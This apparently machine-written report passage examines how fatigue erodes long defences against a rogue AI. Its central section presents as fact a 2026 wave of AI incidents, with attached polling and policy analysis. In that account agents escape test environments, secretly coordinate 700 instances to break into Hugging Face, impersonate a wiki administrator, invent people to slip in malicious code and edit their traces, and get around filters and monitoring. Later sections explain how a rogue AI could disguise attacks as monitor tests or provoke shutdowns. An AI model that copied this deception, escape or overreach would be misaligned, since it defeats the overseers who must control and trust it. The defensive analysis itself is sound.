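Defenders might also relax because they are worried about something else. In 1991, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber and colleagues found some support for this among Argentine farmers, who became less worried about politics when they became more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

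The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone something new to fear. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) compared surveys of British people taken before the pandemic and in its first months, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) also found little evidence in the United States, Italy and China that worry about COVID-19 displaced worry about the climate. But people discussed climate change less on social media during the pandemic, which suggests that their attention was limited even if their capacity for worry was not.

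In a long defence, loss of attention may matter more than loss of fear. During a war or a banking crisis, a minister can remain just as afraid of a rogue agent and still cancel the monthly meeting about it. Opinion polls would then show steady concern while the work stopped. An agent would not need to cause the distraction, since a twenty-year defence will almost certainly coincide with several other emergencies.

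### Successful watches that few people remember

These cases are famous because something went wrong. In 1967, Israel's head of military intelligence, Aharon Yariv, believed that Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to fight Israel, but according to Brookings he kept an alternative in mind and changed his assessment days before war began. Far fewer people study that success than the failure in 1973. The Defense Science Board says that American nuclear forces performed competently for decades before they declined, and it found in 2008 that the Navy's submarine force had kept its nuclear focus.

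A mobilisation that prevents a war can look unnecessary. The historical evidence is against a common Israeli account that Israel's mobilisation in May 1973 deterred an imminent attack by Egypt and Syria. But if the account had been true, critics would still have seen an expensive mobilisation and no war.

If 100 organisations each guarded against a grave danger for 30 years, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious lapse in any year, there would be about 30 lapses. Historians would write about those and say little about the other 2,970 years of competent work, so a collection of failures cannot show how often institutions relax. But even at that low rate, each organisation would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one lapse in 30 years. Many lapses do no lasting harm because nobody exploits them, as at Minot, but a rogue agent watching for a lapse could attack during one.

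## How people and institutions responded to repeated AI incidents

During 2026, AI agents from several leading laboratories got out of the systems meant to contain them, often enough that people could have grown used to it. Pollsters asked Americans about AI before and after the worst of these incidents, sometimes using identical wording. The polls, along with what laboratories and governments did in the same months, offer some early evidence on whether repeated incidents make people less concerned or more.

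### The incidents

The most serious incident took place in July. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined in the attack. In less than a week, the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board. They were looking for a way to work out the answer to any exercise, which was in effect cheating.

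Reports of other cases followed. An agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged this in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board, and imitated its administrator's username using a lookalike Cyrillic letter.

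By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped from test environments or tried to get around monitoring. Some of these episodes occurred while staff were deliberately provoking the models, but others affected the outside world, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reports by Axios and others. For example, OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public websites. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The models had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

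Nobody has shown that any of these agents was trying to wear people down. Most seem to have been pursuing tasks that people had given them, but in ways nobody wanted, and Techdirt objects to calling them "rogue". Developers disclosed many of the incidents themselves, so the public usually knew that AI was responsible, which satisfies the attribution condition for a warning shot. The incidents are therefore an easier test for the survival argument than a hidden campaign would be. They also test it over only a short period, since the latest American poll discussed here dates from October, three months after the break-in.

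### Answers to identical questions

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). In September, the figures were 53 and 34 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A sample the size of March's (1,397 people) has a margin of error of at least 2.6 points, so chance could easily explain the two-point difference.

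This is the cleanest comparison of public opinion before and after the break-in, and it shows almost no change. But the question is about everyday life, which the attack on Hugging Face changed for almost nobody. Someone who had become much more afraid of a catastrophe could still have given the same answer as in the spring.

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked a question closer to existential stakes: how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The table combines its surveys from April 2023, November 2023 and spring 2026 with a survey from late 2024 that used the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

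| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March to April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 survey. The change from 2024 was 9 points, and if the 2024 survey had a similar margin, a change of more than about 5.4 points is unlikely to be chance. Concern about extinction therefore seems to have faded and come back, much as Ukrainians' readiness to endure did. It came back before the July break-in, so that attack cannot have caused the rise.

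YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. The bias matters less when a pollster asks the same kind of panel the same question over several years, although the panel may change.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) draws on a randomly recruited panel. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent through three more years of news about AI. The latest survey, in June 2026, ended about a week before the agents began their attack.

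Some other worries were already growing before the summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34 to 40 per cent in YouGov's earlier surveys and had reached 46 per cent by spring 2026. Worry will probably be higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, but the increase should not be attributed entirely to the incidents.

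### A widening political divide

National totals can also hide differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. The share among conservatives was 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2023.

It isn't clear how much of the liberals' rise came after the break-in. If liberals make up between a quarter and a third of American adults, a 19-point rise among them would add only 5 or 6 points to the national total. Much of the rise could have happened before the spring survey, which was too small to detect a change of that size reliably.

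Party politics is one likely cause. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). This may lead his supporters to discount the incidents and his opponents to take them more seriously. In late September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

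Repeated incidents might therefore divide the public instead of making everyone more tired or more alert. That would be a problem for a defence that has to last for decades. If only one political party believes in the danger, protection could lapse after an election even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

### Differences that come from wording

Quinnipiac's September poll attracted attention because 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Compared with YouGov's 45 per cent in the spring, this looks like a rise of 28 points in six months.

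The way the pollsters asked explains part of that gap. YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18 per cent did. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and only about 2 per cent gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 54 per cent were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74 per cent in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap to 20 points. People can also agree more easily that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race. Public concern may have grown as well, but we cannot tell from these two polls.

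Other polls in 2026 worded their questions differently again. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters just before the summer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a September poll, and ABC News commissioned another in October with The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos.

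| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May to June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC News, October | AI's growth brings a high risk of extinction | 33% |
| YouGov, March to April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Express Tribune, September | A moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

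Comparing almost any two rows could suggest a trend. Polls on the pace of AI even appear to show concern falling. In May, 71 per cent told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast, whereas 64 per cent said so in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre (Bull, 2026). The pollsters and samples differed, so this fall of 7 points is no more reliable than the rise of 28.

Small changes of wording can even produce inconsistent answers. In March 2026, YouGov found 41 per cent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Weeks later, 45 per cent were concerned that AI would. Since AI is a technology, the first share should be at least as large as the second. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is a reason to doubt that people answer from a settled estimate of the danger.

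Asking whether people are "concerned" is also a poor way to measure perceived stakes. Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 per cent chance may be very concerned because it would be so terrible, while someone who thinks it has a 20 per cent chance may feel little about it.

### Belief, attention and priority

Just before the break-in, 27 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters in the poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, did not name AI.

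This fits poorly with the survival argument, which assumes that people who expect to lose everything will make preventing that their top priority. Some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future, or may have given a dramatic answer because it had no consequences for them. Others may believe that politicians can't do anything about the danger, in which case the survival argument itself would give them no reason to prioritize preventing it.

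Public attention to AI was already fairly steady. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of largely the same Americans, one in February and March and the other in June and July. The share who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 per cent in the first and 76 per cent in the second. The second survey ended on 19 July, so it mostly covers the months before the break-in and could not capture the effect of the heavy news coverage in September.

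Opinion moved on only one of the main issues the two surveys tracked. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent, which could be chance. Opinion about AI can evidently change fast when the subject is concrete and close to home, like a data centre that people can see. A rogue AI running a deniable campaign from inside a computer network would be harder to see, and would try to avoid becoming that kind of subject.

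People's use of AI is harder to interpret. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, though the summer holidays may have contributed. In October, half of Britons were still using AI every week despite their worries, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. This could be a free-rider problem rather than hypocrisy or fatigue, since one person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and does almost nothing to make the world safer.

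Most Americans would accept slower AI progress. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent favoured slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

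These answers are weak evidence that people would pay for protection. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do them more harm than good, so a slowdown may have seemed like a benefit to many who chose it. Asking whether they would pay another $1,000 a year in tax for protection would be a more demanding test.

### Costs that laboratories accepted

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for two weeks in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face. This was a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. It announced a second pause on 26 September, to last until it had improved its safeguards and the models' alignment.

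The second pause suggests that concern inside OpenAI had grown. An agent had escaped from its test environment on 20 September, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still regarded the Hugging Face attack as the most severe incident so far. If a less serious escape was enough to halt training again, OpenAI had probably become more willing to pause. However, the company was also facing a series of embarrassing disclosures that week and may have acted partly to protect its reputation.

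OpenAI also said that it expected further pauses as its models became more capable. Pausing to investigate a fault could become a routine precaution. But people who expect escapes as an ordinary part of training may start to accept them, as NASA engineers came to accept damaged seals. If OpenAI ended later pauses because a deadline was approaching, rather than because it had fixed the problem, that would suggest this was happening.

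Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations safer but less realistic, since many of the tasks agents do for customers involve the internet. Anthropic has also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, according to Parekh.

Other responses were public appeals, which required less sacrifice. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. These appeals may be sincere, since a company in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes could sensibly refuse to slow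 down alone while asking the government to slow everyone down.

The laboratories made these sacrifices even though the known incidents had killed nobody, which mildly supports the survival argument. But they also had other motives, since angry customers and lawsuits can hurt a company long before a rogue agent threatens anyone's survival. Pausing for a third or tenth time, after the press had lost interest, would be a stronger test of their resolve.

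### What governments did

The US government showed in June that it could intervene quickly. According to Parekh, it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models after someone claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on one of them. The restriction was costly for a major company, but the government imposed it before the break-in and in response to possible misuse by people.

After the summer's incidents, President Trump relied largely on voluntary promises. He met AI executives at the White House in late September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. He has also announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Company leaders have since proposed laws on pacing (see the next section).

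Voter fatigue doesn't seem to explain this restraint. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in the spring and 68 per cent in the summer. In September, 91 per cent told Quinnipiac that it was important for the country to establish guardrails. Politicians may have judged that few people would base their vote on the issue, as Jain's poll suggests, or they may have worried more about falling behind China. Even if fatigue played no part, the restraint casts doubt on the survival argument's fourth premise, that institutions act on what they know.

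California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true. Lawsuits are slow, but they are useful in a long conflict because lawyers and judges must keep working on a case after the public has stopped thinking about it.

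### How long detection took

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police considered the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing the incident "unacceptable".

This is evidence about people's ability to detect incidents more than their willingness to respond. Anthropic could not decide how much to spend on stopping false tips from its model until it knew that the model was sending them. A hidden agent might escape notice in a similar way, since a message from an AI system looked like ordinary junk to the people who received it. An agent that did something similar every week would act eight more times during a two-month delay. An agent running on stolen computers would be harder to trace, because no developer would have records of its actions.

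Other incidents involved different kinds of delay. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the 20 September escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later, so a faster decision would have helped more than a faster alarm. OpenAI also seems to have known about its agents' behaviour on the German wiki months before the public did. That was a failure to disclose, and a company may stay silent out of embarrassment or caution even if its staff are alert and worried.

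Outsiders found some of the activity. Between April and June, OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site and got around a filter meant to block them. The public learned of this in late September from an independent report that used data from Transluce, an AI research firm. At the AI Security Institute, an agent raised the first alarm by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that avoided such a conspicuous tool might have gone unnoticed for longer.

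The backlog could hide clear evidence of a dangerous agent among thousands of episodes in which a model had merely cheated on a test. AI systems can help to sort the cases, but this risk remains until someone has examined them all. If the laboratories had 30,000 episodes to review and each took an hour, they would need about 15 people working full-time for a year. Altman has admitted that OpenAI's review is going more slowly than the company would like.

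## Measures that keep protection in place when attention fades

Protection often lapses because nobody acts to maintain it. A budget runs out, an alert goes unread, or a monthly meeting drops off the calendar. Defenders can set up some kinds of protection to continue unless somebody deliberately stops them. The right arrangement depends on the kind of fatigue, since an analyst who has stopped looking needs different help from a minister who no longer believes in the danger.

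### Fewer decisions and well-timed rest

After interviewing weary computer users, NIST recommended that organisations limit how many security decisions people face, make the right action easy to choose, and design systems so that people can decide consistently. A company might install updates automatically, put a "report" button beside every message, and use the same login procedure everywhere.

If an employee makes 20 security decisions each working day and gets one in a thousand dangerously wrong, she makes about five dangerous mistakes a year. If the company cuts the decisions to four a day, she makes about one, even if she is just as tired. But NIST reports no measured effect for its recommendations. Consistency also makes login requests easier to forge, because an agent has only one design to copy.

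The evidence on rest is better. European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a ten-minute break or change tasks. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory test in which 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour. Those who took breaks detected threats no better than those who worked straight through, but they reported less distress.

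In a four-month trial at a European airport, another group could screen real baggage for up to an hour. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they examined many images a minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired, and stopped after about 35 minutes on average, so the trial does not show that longer compulsory sessions would be harmless.

Limiting each person's workload may matter more than frequent breaks. A limit is hard to keep when an agent can set off thousands of alerts, because someone else has to read the alerts above it. Rotating staff also requires trained replacements, which a small team may not have.

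### Test threats among real ones

Many airports add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 per cent of real bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. The added pictures make threats seem less rare, which should reduce misses.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried probe trials on students searching for letters. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0 per cent of the targets without probe trials and 75.6 per cent with them, with no significant change in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

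Test images avoid the drawback of ordinary feedback, from which people mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that test images help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

The tests need to resemble the real threat. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the tests contained only one of these letters, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Test attacks based on last year's frauds might therefore do little to help analysts notice a new method.

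The gains may also be smaller in a workplace than in the laboratory. Tests made up between a sixth and a quarter of the images in Becker and colleagues' first two experiments, far more than at airports. An analyst with ten attacks among 1,000 alerts would need 980 added tests for half of her alerts to be real or simulated attacks, which would nearly double her work. Hiring a second analyst might be a better use of the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case.

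Test images can also measure attention. Buser compared screeners' scores on them with the results of 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the images were more likely to catch the smugglers. But a reasonably reliable score required about 100 test images per screener. An analyst who reads 48 alerts a day, of which 3 per cent are tests, would take about 14 working weeks to see that many, so a supervisor would be slow to notice a sudden decline.

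People may also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out that some of the images used to test baggage screeners look unrealistic. A rogue AI that knew about the tests could also make a real attack look like one. Defenders would have to check every supposed test against a list that the AI could not read or alter.

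### Judging small incidents together

A shared incident record addresses the loss of belief that a rogue agent exists. Suppose that each odd incident is 1.1 times as likely if a rogue agent exists as if it does not, and that investigators initially put the probability that one exists at 0.1 per cent. A company that sees five such incidents should raise its estimate only to 0.16 per cent, and would reasonably do nothing. Investigators who could see 100 such incidents in one record should raise theirs to 93 per cent.

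That leap depends on the incidents being independent. If a few software faults caused most of them, the 100 incidents might carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, in which case the estimate should be about 0.7 per cent. A record therefore has to show which incidents share a cause. It also has to include cases that turned out to be burglary or bad software, because a record of only unexplained incidents would make an agent seem far too likely.

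Records also help with detection. An organisation that the agent attacks only once has no other attack to compare it with, but investigators with reports of 104 attacks can check more than 5,000 pairs of attacks for shared code or bank accounts.

Governments have started to build channels for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed legislation, discussed below, would also make AI companies disclose serious incidents. But a low-level campaign consists of incidents that look trivial, so a duty to report only serious ones could miss nearly all of it.

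Companies may also hide small failures for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment. A neutral body could accept reports in confidence, as long as it kept enough detail to link related cases. A rogue AI might then flood that body with invented incidents, much as worthless reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers. Requiring some physical or financial evidence with each report would make that harder, though it would also exclude some true reports.

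### Plans made before a warning shot

Defenders can also decide in advance how to respond to a warning shot. A plan could specify what evidence counts as one, who decides and what to do first. RAND's players found some measures worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating compromised data centres. These are the easiest to plan because defenders can take them without waiting for attribution.

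Planning early also gives people less reason to bend the criteria, because nobody yet knows which company an event will embarrass or which party it will help. After an event, people who have long wanted stricter rules may be tempted to overstate weak evidence, and each exaggerated warning could make the next one less credible. A useful plan would therefore also describe events that do not meet the criteria.

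Harassment may never produce a single event dramatic enough to set off such a plan, so defenders could add a trigger for the total number of incidents. If investigators normally fail to explain about 20 incidents a year, chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than one year in a hundred. Defenders would have to keep the baseline fixed, because if they recalculated it from recent years, an agent could raise the number of incidents slowly and never set off the trigger. But a fixed baseline would eventually cause false alarms if ordinary crime increased.

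There is little evidence that such plans work. The European exercises described earlier suggest that a lack of triggers wastes time, but they do not show that officials would follow a plan they had written ten years earlier. Regular rehearsals could show whether anyone still knew what the plan contained.

### Money and rules that continue by default

Multi-year funding protects against a temporary loss of willingness to pay, such as the collapse in pandemic grants after COVID-19. Suppose a defence needs a new vote every year, and each vote has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The defence has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 years. If legislators vote only every five years, with the same chance of failure each time, it faces four votes in that period and its chance of surviving them all is about 81 per cent.

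Multi-year funding loses its advantage over annual votes if larger sums attract more opposition. A single five-year vote with a 23 per cent chance of failure is no safer than five annual votes with a 5 per cent chance each. Legislators can also take money back. In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional attacks, but later moved some of the money to other programmes. Long commitments may also keep paying for a defence that no longer works. An independent review halfway through would help, provided the money continued unless legislators voted to stop it.

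Fixed responses protect decisions in a similar way. A rule might require a laboratory to stop training whenever a model escapes, even if staff have grown used to escapes, until an outside investigator has found the cause. A rule can also prevent defenders from quietly lowering their goal, for example by requiring a yearly search for unexplained computing power even when every payment system is working.

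### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposes rules of this kind for companies at or near the frontier of AI. He wants legislation built on five principles, but calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Parekh explains that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and companies could not go ahead with models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards.

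Companies would also have to wait a proposed 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). These rules cover AI development and would not help find an agent that had already escaped. They are still a good example of protection that does not depend on mood, since the wait would begin whether or not anyone at the company felt alarmed.

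Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap partly to investor pressure. If a company trained a stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research about half the time, and a 14-day wait about 8 per cent of the time. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice in a close race. But according to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them more easily than it could escape a legal requirement.

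David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to hold back smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb. A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company earning $100 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Sacks adds that the system could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

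Limiting the rules to frontier companies addresses much of this, though a young company approaching the frontier would still pay the full cost. The limit also leaves smaller models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, especially the ones people can download and modify. A rogue agent might find those models useful because nobody has to assess them.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline AI companies. Lawsuits can continue after the public has lost interest, but injured people can sue only if they know who harmed them, and nobody could sue after extinction. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers Anthropic's idea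 of good safety practice far too weak.

### Repeal, provocation and tired overseers

A public tired of the burden of protection can elect a government that repeals the rules, or the rules may never pass at all. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Rules have an advantage only after they pass, when repealing them takes a visible decision that opponents can fight.

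Having both federal and state laws would help keep protection in place. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. If a federal law and a state law each had a 40 per cent chance of repeal over 20 years, and the two were independent, the chance of losing both would be 16 per cent. They would not be fully independent, however, because a change in the national mood would threaten both at once.

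Rules are harder to protect from quiet neglect than from repeal. The crews at Minot were required to check missiles but skipped the checks. Unannounced tests, like the covert ones at airports, can reveal whether people still follow a rule, but someone has to keep funding the tests and acting on the results.

An agent could also set off fixed responses on purpose. Suppose an alarm that shuts down part of a payment network goes off 100 times a year, five of them because of real attacks, and each shutdown costs 100 units. Shutting down every time costs 10,000 units a year. If staff first run a check that costs 2 units, correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the real attacks, the yearly cost falls to about 1,150 units, but defenders miss one real attack every four years on average. The check is worthwhile unless a missed attack would cost more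 than about 35,000 units.

Responses that cause little disruption, such as saving records and isolating one machine, can therefore be automatic, while more disruptive ones should usually need confirmation. For an attack that could end in extinction, the same calculation may favour shutting down at once, and defenders would have to accept that an agent could sometimes provoke a needless shutdown. Each provocation would leave evidence, and repeated provocations would be suspicious.

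Requiring human confirmation makes the system depend on tired people again, and so does automation. Buser cites research showing that people rely more on automated aids when their workload is high. If software sorts the alerts, the people who oversee it have the even duller job of looking for its rare mistakes.

Random checks of the alerts a filter discards can reveal that it often discards real attacks, but they are less likely to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 alerts a day, including ten real attacks. An analyst checks 100 of the discarded alerts each day and recognises 70 per cent of the attacks she sees. She has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one within a month. If the filter discards only one attack a week, her chance is about 31 per cent over a whole year. Defenders would learn more by sending realistic test attacks through the filter and counting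 how many it discards, although this would not show whether it also discards attacks that nobody had thought to imitate.
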